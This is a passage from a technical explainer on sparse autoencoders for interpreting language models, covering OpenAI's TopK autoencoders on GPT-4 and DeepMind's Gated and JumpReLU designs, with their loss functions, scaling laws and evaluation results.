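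TopK SAEs also adapt to the $k$ they were trained with, so their reconstruction gets worse when they run with a much larger $k$. Gao and colleagues mostly prevented this by training with several values of $k$ at once.

OpenAI kept two parts of Anthropic's 2023 recipe, the unit-length decoder directions and the gradient correction that goes with them. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't need the unit-length constraint, but Gao and colleagues kept it because it slightly reduced the reconstruction error.

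### Keeping latents alive

TopK doesn't prevent dead latents, and a small $k$ can make them more likely. A latent that never ranks among the $k$ largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so nothing moves it closer to being selected. Makhzani and Frey saw this on handwritten digits at $k = 15$. A few hidden units were selected early in training, improved as a result, and kept being selected. To prevent this, they started with $k = 100$ and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, so that every unit had a chance to learn first.

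Gao and colleagues used two other measures. One was to initialize each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, as Anthropic had also done in April 2024, and let them diverge during training. This initialization substantially lowered both the final error and the number of dead latents.

The other measure was an auxiliary loss that they called AuxK. It works as follows:

1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens.
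2. Reconstruct the input as usual and compute the error that remains, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and decode them into an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of that error.
4. Add the squared difference between the two to the loss, with a small weight $\alpha$, typically 1/32:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2$$

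The dead latents thus learn to represent whatever the live ones don't capture. A dead latent becomes live again once its pre-activation ranks in the ordinary top $k$ on some token.

AuxK resembles Anthropic's ghost gradients, but it uses only the few hundred most promising dead latents and reuses pre-activations the encoder has already computed. It therefore adds only about 10% to training compute, while ghost gradients roughly doubled it. The exact settings made little difference. At large scale, the auxiliary loss was very occasionally an invalid number (NaN), and the team set it to zero on those steps to keep the run from collapsing.

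Gao and colleagues tested the measures on SAEs with 2 million latents, trained on the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Without them, up to 90% of latents died. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally declined. In the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, which used both, 7% of latents (a little over a million) were dead.

By the same test of 10 million tokens, 65% of latents were dead in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE. The difference may not be due to TopK, because the two SAEs also differed in size, language model, data and length of training. Gao and colleagues also trained ReLU SAEs, using resampling on GPT-2 small and a gradually rising penalty on GPT-4, and these had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs or fewer. Countermeasures against dead latents seem to matter more than the activation function.

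### Testing for shrinkage

TopK's loss implies that it avoids shrinkage, but Gao and colleagues also checked this on trained SAEs. They ran the encoder on an input, noted which latents were active, and froze both that selection and the decoder. They then searched for the positive activations of those latents that minimized reconstruction error. If an SAE underestimates its activations, the search should raise them.

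The search raised activations on average in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller, with no tendency to go up or down. This is good evidence that the L1 penalty holds activations down and TopK does not.

Correcting the activations of L1 SAEs closed only part of the gap with TopK SAEs, so shrinkage can't be the only problem with L1 training. The rest of the gap must come from which latents the L1-trained encoder selects or from the directions its decoder learned. Rescaling the activations of a trained L1 SAE, as Anthropic had suggested in April, could therefore recover only some of the lost performance.

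Refinement also noticeably improved TopK SAEs, in both reconstruction error and the language model's predictions. Their encoder has no bias towards small values, but it still estimates every activation with one matrix multiplication, while the best strengths for overlapping directions depend on which other latents are active. Makhzani and Frey had described their method as a shortcut for a classical algorithm that selects a set of directions and then solves for the best strengths exactly. The refinement experiment restores the exact step, which is too slow to run on every token during training.

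### The GPT-4 run

Gao and colleagues did most of their detailed testing on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. For the scaling studies they used a series of increasingly large models with GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, up to GPT-4 itself. They read the residual stream five sixths of the way through these models, because a layer near the end should contain many features but the very last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

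Before training, OpenAI subtracted the average entry from each activation vector and scaled the vector to length 1. This makes every token count equally, whereas Anthropic scaled all vectors by a single constant, so longer vectors count for more. In GPT-2 small, the difference matters most for the first token of a passage, whose vector is more than ten times as long as the others in most layers.

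The largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens, five times as many tokens as each SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Most of OpenAI's experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens, 32 times the size of Anthropic's, to use parallel processors more efficiently. At that batch size, 40 billion tokens take about 305,000 training steps. The team split this SAE across 512 shards and used specialised code for sparse operations, which made training at this scale practical.

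Even so, Gao and colleagues did not have the compute to train it until its error stopped falling. They also trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. An autoencoder trained on such short passages could not learn a latent for something that develops over several pages.

One of the latents that OpenAI published is active on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Others respond to the same concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, acknowledged that many latents had no clear pattern or were active on text unrelated to their apparent meaning. The team also said it lacked good ways to check whether an interpretation was valid.

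### Scaling with compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts error from the resources used. Gao and colleagues first followed Anthropic's approach and looked for the lowest error at each compute budget, whatever the number of latents. For SAEs on GPT-4 they found

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $L$ is the normalized MSE and $C$ is the training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The second term falls by about 18% with each tenfold increase in compute. An SAE trained with a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute should have a normalized MSE of 0.31, and a hundred times as much compute should lower this to 0.24. The smallest SAEs did not fit the trend.

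Gao and colleagues called this compute-based way of choosing an SAE's size "arguably unprincipled." A language model exists to make predictions, so it makes sense to pick the size that predicts best for a given amount of compute. But people train an SAE for its latents and have little use for the reconstruction. A larger SAE also has an easier task at the same $k$, because the choice of which latents to activate can carry more information. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 426 bits with 131,072 latents and about 650 bits with 16.8 million. A larger SAE can use those extra bits to lower its error even if its latents are no better.

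The objection also applies to Anthropic's scaling study, even though that study used error plus an L1 penalty rather than error alone. The penalty increases with the total strength of the active latents, but not with the number of latents they are chosen from.

### Scaling with size and sparsity

The alternative was to train each SAE until its error had almost stopped falling, and then measure how the final error depends on the number of latents $n$. This gives the best reconstruction the method can achieve at each size. Larger SAEs still have an advantage, but it no longer determines when training stops. The team said that in practice one would stop somewhere between the two extremes.

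The best learning rate for training to convergence was about four times smaller than the best rate for a fixed compute budget, and the largest rate that still converged fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, an SAE with 128 times as many latents needs about 23 times as many tokens, so at a fixed $k$ the average latent would be active on less than a fifth as many tokens during training. Gao and colleagues pointed out that the token requirement can't keep growing more slowly than $n$ indefinitely, since each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

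For SAEs on GPT-4 they fitted one law to size and sparsity together:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

The logarithms are natural. In the first term, the constant is $\alpha = -0.50$, and the coefficients are $\beta_k = 0.26$ for $\log k$, $\beta_n = -0.017$ for $\log n$ and $\gamma = -0.042$ for the product of the two logarithms. In the second term, the constant is $\zeta = -1.32$ and the coefficient of $\log k$ is $\eta = -0.085$. The first term falls as the SAE grows. The second is called the irreducible loss because it does not depend on $n$, so adding latents cannot reduce it.

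At $k = 32$, $\log k$ is about 3.47. The first term becomes $e^{0.401 - 0.163\log n}$, or $1.49\,n^{-0.163}$, and the floor is $e^{-1.615}$, or about 0.20. For 131,072 latents, the first term is 0.22, which gives a normalized MSE of about 0.42. For 16.8 million latents, it is 0.10, which gives about 0.30. The table also covers $k = 128$.

| Latents | $k$ | Part that depends on size | Floor | Predicted normalized MSE |
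|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 16.8 million | 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 128 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

At $k = 32$, making the SAE 128 times larger removes more than half of the error that depends on size, but less than a third of the total error. Extra latents help more at $k = 128$, because a negative $\gamma$ means the error falls faster with size as $k$ rises. The values for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations, since the only SAE of that size had not converged. The law holds only when $k$ is far below the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

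The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, because an SAE with enough latents can reconstruct anything. They included it because the law fitted the data much better with it. They tentatively suggested that activations contain parts with different amounts of structure, down to pure noise. To test how error on noise scales, they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional vectors with $k = 32$. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small's activations. A tenfold increase in latents removes about 9% of the error on noise, but about 45% of the size-dependent error on real activations. The error on noise inside real activations would fall so slowly that it would look like a floor at any practical size.

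The floor's value is much less certain than its existence. It is 0.09 in the compute law, but in the joint law it is 0.20 for $k = 32$ and 0.16 even for $k = 512$. With unlimited compute, the two laws should approach the same value for the same $k$. Gao and colleagues warned that their individual power-law fits were noisy, especially on GPT-4, because they had tried only a coarse set of learning rates.

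At $k = 32$, larger models in the GPT-4 series needed SAEs with more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. OpenAI suggested that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. If $k$ stays small, however, even that many latents may leave substantial error. The joint scaling law, extrapolated far beyond the data to a billion latents at $k = 32$, still predicts a normalized MSE of about 0.25.

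### Two scores for the same reconstruction

Reconstruction error treats all parts of the activation vector alike, although some matter much more than others to what the language model does next. So Gao and colleagues, like Bricken and colleagues, also ran the language model on the SAE's reconstruction and measured the rise in its prediction loss, which they called downstream loss. When they held L0 fixed and varied only the SAE's size, downstream loss followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is therefore a reasonable guide to downstream loss among SAEs that differ only in size.

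It is hard to judge how bad a given rise in loss is. Anthropic and DeepMind had reported the share of loss recovered, where 0% means that the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss as much as setting the activations to zero. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2% on this measure, which sounds nearly perfect.

Gao and colleagues preferred to evaluate the SAE by how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstruction. They found it would take 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so by this standard, using the reconstruction loses the improvement GPT-4 gained from the remaining 90%.

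Both scores describe the same rise in loss but compare it with different things. The residual stream carries nearly everything that earlier layers have computed, so setting it to zero ruins the model's predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the residual stream is set to zero. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of the difference leaves the loss at 2.18. But a language model's loss falls slowly with training compute, and the last few tenths require the most compute, so a model with a loss of 2.18 might have needed only a tenth as much.

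The compute comparison is more informative for a large model, because almost any reconstruction gives a lower loss than setting the activations to zero. However, equal average loss does not mean equal abilities, so GPT-4 running on reconstructed activations might fail at quite different things from a smaller model that predicts text equally well.

### Probes, explanations and ablations

An SAE could score well on downstream loss even if nobody understood its latents, so the team used three more measures to examine the latents directly, mostly on GPT-2 small.

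One was to check for features that a good SAE ought to contain. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a product review is positive, whether a passage is in Portuguese, or whether a named person is an athlete. For each task they took every latent in turn, fitted a simple classifier to its pre-activation $z_i$, and kept the lowest loss that any latent achieved:

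$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) - (1-y)\log\left(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, 0 or 1, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The probe loss is the average over the 61 tasks. It takes little compute, and on GPT-4 it improved as the SAEs trained, although they were not trained on the tasks. The team acknowledged that it is noisy and relies on people being able to guess which features a language model has. It also uses pre-activations, from before TopK selects latents, so a low probe loss shows that some latent's encoder points in a useful direction, but not that the latent is active when it should be.

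Gao and colleagues next measured whether latents have simple explanations, and they worried about explanations that are too broad. Earlier OpenAI work had found a neuron active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation "active on *stop*" got a high score. Such an explanation has good recall, because it covers most of the activations, but poor precision, because it also covers many cases where the neuron is inactive. The problem gets worse with larger SAEs, because their latents are more specific.

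Testing precision with GPT-4 as the judge was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used an improved version of an existing method, Neuron to Graph. It takes a few passages that activate a latent and cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still activates it. It then tries replacing individual tokens to find which ones don't matter. This produces short token patterns with gaps, which a computer can check against new text. They reported that these patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one latent, and 0.06 and 0.05 for another. A low score may only mean that the latent responds to something more abstract than a string of tokens.

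OpenAI also ran GPT-2 small with every latent's activation replaced by the value that the token patterns in its explanation predicted. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a bigram model, which guesses the next token from the current one alone, but it still lost most of what the SAE's reconstruction had preserved.

The last measure was how many of the model's next-token scores change when a latent is removed. If a latent stands for one specific thing, removing it should change the scores of only a few tokens. The team removed latents one at a time and recorded the change in the score of every token in the vocabulary, at that position and the ones after it, 16 positions in all. They summarised the changes with $(L_1/L_2)^2$, where $L_1$ is the sum of their absolute values and $L_2$ is their length as a vector. This equals 1 if a single score changes and $N$ if $N$ scores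 change equally, so it acts as a count of the scores affected. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the scores, compared with about 60% for removing one dimension of the residual stream, which is close to what random changes would give.

All of these measures generally improved as the number of latents grew, which supports building larger SAEs. The best value of $k$ depends on the measure. With more active latents, token patterns explained each latent less well, but probe loss improved and the effects of removing a latent became more concentrated. Both gains reversed at $k = 512$, which is close to GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. At that value, many latents were active on a large share of tokens.

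## DeepMind's gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

DeepMind published the Gated SAE in April 2024, shortly before OpenAI's TopK paper. It kept the L1 penalty but used it only to choose which latents are active, so the penalty no longer lowered their activations. In July the same group introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which dropped L1 and trained a threshold for each latent with a penalty on L0 itself. The group released hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs in August.

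### Separating detection from estimation

A ReLU encoder uses one number for two purposes. The latent is active if the number is above zero, and the size of the number sets how much of the decoder direction goes into the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that detection needs the L1 penalty, because otherwise nothing would make the SAE sparse. For estimating strength, the penalty only does harm, because it causes shrinkage. They therefore gave the encoder a separate path for each purpose and penalised only the detection path:

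$$\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}$$

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}) > 0]\;\odot\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The bracketed expression is the gate, which equals 1 for each latent with a positive gate score and 0 for the others. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each latent's gate value by its magnitude. A latent with a gate score of 0.3 and a magnitude of 1.8 has an activation of 1.8. If its gate score were −0.1, its activation would be 0.

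Two complete encoders would give the SAE 50% more parameters. To avoid this, the two paths share their directions. Each latent's magnitude weights are its gate weights multiplied by a learned positive number:

$$(W_{\text{mag}})_{ij} = e^{r_i}\,(W_{\text{gate}})_{ij}$$

Each latent then has only two more parameters than in a ReLU SAE, $r_i$ and an extra bias. With the weights shared this way, the gated encoder computes the same function as the JumpReLU encoder that DeepMind introduced in July.

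### Three loss terms

The gate is hard to train because it is a step function. A small change in a gate score almost never changes the gate's output, so the reconstruction error sends no gradient back through the gate. Penalising the number of open gates would not help, because that number has no slope either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by training the gate scores as if they were the activations of an ordinary L1 SAE:

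$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda\sum_i g_i}_{\text{sparsity}} + \underbrace{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{aux}}\|_2^2}_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gate score of latent $i$, or zero if that score is negative, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{aux}}$ is the reconstruction decoded from these values instead of from the activations.

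The reconstruction term trains the decoder and the magnitude path. The sparsity term is an L1 penalty on the positive gate scores. With only these two terms, the gate biases would get gradients only from the sparsity term, and training would keep lowering them. The auxiliary term counters this by feeding the positive gate scores directly into the decoder and measuring how well they reconstruct the input. A gate score therefore stays positive only where the latent helps reconstruction enough to outweigh the L1 penalty.

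In the earlier example, where a single latent has to reproduce the number 2 with $\lambda = 1$, the gate score settles at 1.5, the same underestimate as in an L1 SAE. But the gate uses only the sign of the score, so it opens, and the magnitude path, which has no penalty, outputs 2. If the true value is 0.4, the gate score falls to zero and the latent stays off. The Gated SAE therefore still drops weak features because of L1, but it reproduces the others at full strength.

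The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradient changes the gate but not the decoder directions. L1 shrinks the gate scores, and a decoder trained on them would be fitted to distorted values. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder in a test on a one-layer model, reconstruction got worse at a given L0. But freezing may not matter in every training setup. In July they trained a version with an unfrozen decoder and the decoder-norm-weighted penalty, and it reconstructed about as well as the original.

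Running the decoder twice adds 50% to the computation in each training step. Total training time usually increases by much less, because most of it is spent producing the language model's activations or reading them from disk.

### Half as many active latents

DeepMind compared Gated SAEs with L1 SAEs on three language models, the one-layer GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, the team trained SAEs at several layers, on the residual stream and on the outputs of the MLP and of attention, which moves information between tokens. The L1 SAEs had 50% more latents to make up for the extra computation that gating requires.

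The main claim was that at many of these sites a Gated SAE needs only half as many active latents for the same fidelity, measured as the share of prediction loss recovered. The conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, lists results for individual runs. The table pairs runs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B that recovered nearly the same share.

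| Site | Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Shrinkage measure $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | L1 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.879 |
| Residual stream | Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.997 |
| MLP output | L1 | 56.8 | 87.23% | 0.894 |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 87.81% | 1.004 |
| Attention output | L1 | 97.3 | 92.52% | 0.878 |
| Attention output | Gated | 55.2 | 92.72% | 0.994 |

The Gated SAEs used 44%, 43% and 57% as many active latents as the L1 SAEs they were paired with, so "half" is a fair summary for this layer. Each L1 SAE in the table had more live latents than its Gated counterpart, so dead latents don't explain the gap.

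Dead latents do explain part of the gap between Gated and L1 SAEs elsewhere. On the residual stream at layer 27, no L1 SAE had more than about 3% of its latents alive, and the best one recovered 62% of the loss. The Gated SAEs recovered between 82% and 90%, with around 30% of their latents alive. A gap that large mainly shows that the L1 training failed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found it unpredictable when latents would die and saw few patterns in which runs were affected.

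The L1 SAEs also followed Anthropic's 2023 recipe, with resampling and unit-length decoder directions. Anthropic published its improved recipe in the same month as the Gated SAE, so these tests did not compare gating with L1 at its best. In Anthropic's June comparison, which used the improved recipe, gated SAEs still had better reconstruction at equal L0.

The percentages also make the reconstructions look better than they are, as with OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE. Gemma-7B's normal loss on the test text is 2.54, and it rises to 19.59 when the residual stream at layer 20 is set to zero. A score of 97.1% therefore means a loss of 3.03, a substantial rise. For attention outputs, even a small rise in loss can lower the score a lot, because setting the attention output at layer 13 to zero raises the loss by only 0.014. Scores from different parts of a model are not comparable, and DeepMind's later SAE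 papers report the rise itself, called delta LM loss.

### Measuring the shrinkage

To test for shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked how much they would have to stretch or shorten all of an SAE's reconstructions to minimise the squared error. The best multiplier is $1/\gamma$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]}$$

and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. An SAE that always outputs 1.5 when it should output 2 has $\gamma = 0.75$. An SAE with no overall bias has $\gamma = 1$. It would be simpler to compare the lengths of the reconstructions with those of the inputs, but this would exaggerate the shrinkage. Even an unbiased SAE misses part of each input, so its reconstructions are shorter on average.

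Gated SAEs had $\gamma$ close to 1 on the one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, so the lengths of their reconstructions had little bias. L1 SAEs on the one-layer model had $\gamma$ below 1, and it fell further as $\lambda$ rose. In the table, the L1 SAE on the residual stream has $\gamma = 0.879$, so its reconstructions would need to be about 14% longer to correct the bias.

But removing shrinkage accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained L1 SAE's encoder and decoder directions and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. This corrected the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. OpenAI's refinement test led to the same conclusion two months later. An L1 penalty must therefore also make the SAE learn worse directions or activate the wrong latents.

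In another experiment, the team tested the decoder directions alone. They discarded the encoders and used gradient pursuit, a slower search algorithm, to choose the active latents and their strengths for each decoder. The directions from Gated SAEs did slightly better at most levels of sparsity, but the best L1 decoder, from an SAE trained with about 99 active latents, was comparable to the best gated one, from an SAE trained with about 20. The search also improved on the gated encoder by much less than on the L1 encoder. Gating therefore seems to improve the decoder a little and the encoder more.

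In other tests on the one-layer model, removing the learned scale $r_i$ made the results slightly worse. So did giving the two paths completely separate weights, even though this made the encoder more flexible. Sharing the directions therefore saves parameters without making the results worse.

### The human ratings

Better reconstruction would be little use if the latents became harder to understand, so the team ran a rating study. It had twelve rater slots, five for Pythia-2.8B and seven for Gemma-7B, and covered 342 randomly chosen latents. The raters were co-authors or colleagues with experience interpreting SAEs. They saw examples of text that activated each latent and judged whether it was interpretable, answering "no" (0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2), without knowing which SAE it came from.

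The analysis paired each gated latent with an L1 latent from the same model, layer and site that the same person had rated. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. (A figure caption in the conference version gives 95% for this interval, but the text of both versions gives 90%.) A one-sided test gave $p = 0.06$, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues claimed only that gated latents are about as interpretable as L1 latents.

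The small average advantage came mostly from MLP outputs, where gated latents scored 0.40 higher, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.63. The difference was 0.05 on attention outputs and −0.07 on the residual stream, and both intervals included zero. Each breakdown uses only about a third of the data, but the results suggest that a design's effect on interpretability may depend on where in the model the SAE is trained. The residual stream, where Anthropic and OpenAI trained their largest SAEs, showed no benefit.

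Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised some doubts about their own design. L1 SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which increase L0 without improving the reconstruction much. Switching these off after training might close some of the gap with JumpReLU SAEs while barely harming reconstruction. Language models also contain no step functions, so an encoder with a jump in it might detect things that the model can't use. The team saw no sign of this on new text or in the ratings, but neither test measures whether the latents correspond to steps in the model's own computation. The jump also causes trouble for some methods of tracing cause and effect through a network, because they add up gradients along a smooth path.

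### JumpReLU and the L0 penalty

The Gated SAE still used L1 to choose the active latents, and it needed an auxiliary loss to train the gate. JumpReLU removed both. It has a single encoder and applies a separate learned threshold $\theta_i$ to each latent's pre-activation $z$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$$

where $H$ is a step function that equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.4 becomes 0, while one of 0.6 stays at 0.6. A ReLU can remove the 0.4 only if its bias falls by at least 0.4, which would reduce the 0.6 to 0.2 or less.

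The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i H(\pi_i(\mathbf{x})-\theta_i)$$

Here $\pi_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$, so the sum is L0. This avoids both shrinkage and the loophole of longer decoder directions.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder weights on the reconstruction error alone and used the thresholds to control sparsity. TopK autoencoders also train their weights only on reconstruction, with sparsity set by the choice of $k$. However, a JumpReLU latent is active whenever it passes its own threshold, regardless of how many others do, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

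### Why the threshold gets no gradient

Ordinary gradient descent would leave every JumpReLU threshold at its initial value, because the threshold appears in the loss only inside step functions. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and a pre-activation of 1.4 on some token. Raising the threshold to 0.51 changes neither the reconstruction nor L0 on that token, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero. The same holds for almost any other token.

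The expected loss, which is the average over all the tokens the SAE might see, does change. Among millions of tokens, a few have pre-activations between 0.50 and 0.51, and raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 switches the latent off on all of them. As the threshold rises gradually, the latent switches off on more tokens and the expected loss changes smoothly. Training uses gradient descent on random batches to reduce the expected loss, so the slope of the expected loss is the one that matters.

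The slope follows from looking at a small increase $\delta$ in the threshold $\theta_i$. Let $p_i(\theta_i)$ be the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, a measure of how crowded the tokens are there. The increase switches the latent off on a fraction $p_i(\theta_i)\,\delta$ of tokens. Each of those tokens saves $\lambda$ in the sparsity penalty, but it also loses the latent's contribution, which was $\theta_i\mathbf{d}_i$ because the pre-activation was right at the threshold. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the part of the input that the other latents and the decoder bias leave unexplained, the squared error rises by

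$$\|\mathbf{r}\|_2^2 - \|\mathbf{r}-\theta_i\mathbf{d}_i\|_2^2 = 2\theta_i\left(\mathbf{r}-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_i\mathbf{d}_i\right)\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$$

The right-hand side counts the latent at half strength. With that convention for tokens exactly at the threshold, the rise equals $2\theta_i\,(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues call $I_i(\mathbf{x})$. The slope of the expected loss is then

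$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(\mathbf{x})\,\big|\,\pi_i(\mathbf{x})=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

The average inside the parentheses is how much the latent reduces the error, taken only over tokens whose pre-activation equals the threshold. If this average is less than $\lambda$, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. If it is greater than $\lambda$, the threshold falls and the latent becomes active on more tokens.

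In the single-latent example with an accurate encoder and a decoder direction of length 1, switching off a latent with activation $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$ to the error. With $\lambda = 1$, a threshold of 0.5 is too low, because keeping a borderline activation reduces the error by only 0.25 but adds a penalty of 1. The threshold rises until $\theta^2 = \lambda$, which here means $\theta = 1$. The SAE then reproduces a true value of 2 exactly and drops a true value of 0.9, which are the best choices under an L0 penalty.

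### The straight-through estimator as a density estimate

Training code can't use this formula directly because the formula needs the density at the threshold and an average over tokens that sit exactly on it. A batch of a few thousand tokens will almost never contain such a token, so training uses tokens close to the threshold instead.

Suppose 8 of the 4,096 tokens in a batch have pre-activations inside a window 0.001 wide, centred on the threshold. The density there is then about $8/(4{,}096\times 0.001)$, or 1.95. This works like reading the height of one bar in a histogram, and statisticians call the general method kernel density estimation. The average of $I_i$ over the same 8 tokens estimates the other unknown in the formula. For a batch of $N$ tokens and a window of width $\varepsilon$, the combined estimate of the slope is

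$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(\mathbf{x}_\alpha)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(\mathbf{x}_\alpha)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $K$ equals 1 for tokens inside the window and 0 for the rest. Tokens just above the threshold have the latent on and tokens just below have it off, so the latent counts at about half strength on average, as the formula requires.

A programmer can get this estimate without coding it separately. Software for training neural networks works out gradients by multiplying the slopes of each step in the calculation, and it lets the user replace any of those slopes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the real jump when computing the SAE's output, and supplied these substitute slopes, or pseudo-derivatives, when computing gradients:

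$$\frac{\tilde\partial}{\tilde\partial\theta}\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right),\qquad \frac{\tilde\partial}{\tilde\partial\theta}\,H(z-\theta) = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The JumpReLU function jumps by $\theta$ at a single point. The substitute spreads that jump evenly across the window, which gives a slope of size $\theta/\varepsilon$ inside it and zero outside. The step function jumps by 1, so its substitute slope has size $1/\varepsilon$. Both slopes are negative because raising the threshold switches latents off. Putting both substitutes into the loss and averaging over a batch gives exactly the estimate above.

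A substitute slope of this kind is called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace the idea back to the perceptron of 1958. Many uses of it have little justification beyond working in practice, but the JumpReLU version has a firmer basis because it estimates the true slope of the expected loss with respect to the threshold.

That argument does not cover the encoder's weights and biases. Changing them also moves tokens across the threshold, so the expected L0 depends on them too. DeepMind applied the substitute slopes only to the thresholds, so the encoder gets no gradient from this effect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it was not necessarily a problem for the encoder to learn only to reconstruct, but the mathematics does not require this choice.

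### Choosing the window

The width $\varepsilon$, called the bandwidth, trades noise against bias. A narrow window contains few tokens, so the estimates are noisy. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, August 2024) reports that the thresholds then fail to train and the SAEs don't become sparse. A wide window includes tokens far from the threshold, which makes the estimates steadier but biased. The resulting SAEs are sparse but reconstruct less well than they could.

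DeepMind chose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ after trying different values across several models and layers. This value is meaningful only with DeepMind's scaling, in which the training code multiplies all activation vectors by one constant so that their average squared length is 1. The thresholds also start at 0.001. Smoother windows that give more weight to tokens closer to the threshold produced similar results.

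The code trains the logarithm of each threshold, so the threshold can never become negative. It also sets negative pre-activations to zero before applying JumpReLU. This doesn't change the output, but it prevents negative pre-activations from distorting the gradient when a threshold is smaller than half the bandwidth and the window extends below zero. Tom Conerly, a co-author of Anthropic's recipes, helped find errors in an earlier version of the published pseudo-code.

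DeepMind took much of the remaining recipe from Anthropic. It initialised the encoder as the decoder's transpose and raised $\lambda$ from zero over the first 10,000 steps, as in Anthropic's April 2024 update. It also constrained the decoder directions to unit length, as in Anthropic's 2023 recipe. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that dropping this constraint did not change the sparsity-fidelity curve.

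### DeepMind's case for JumpReLU

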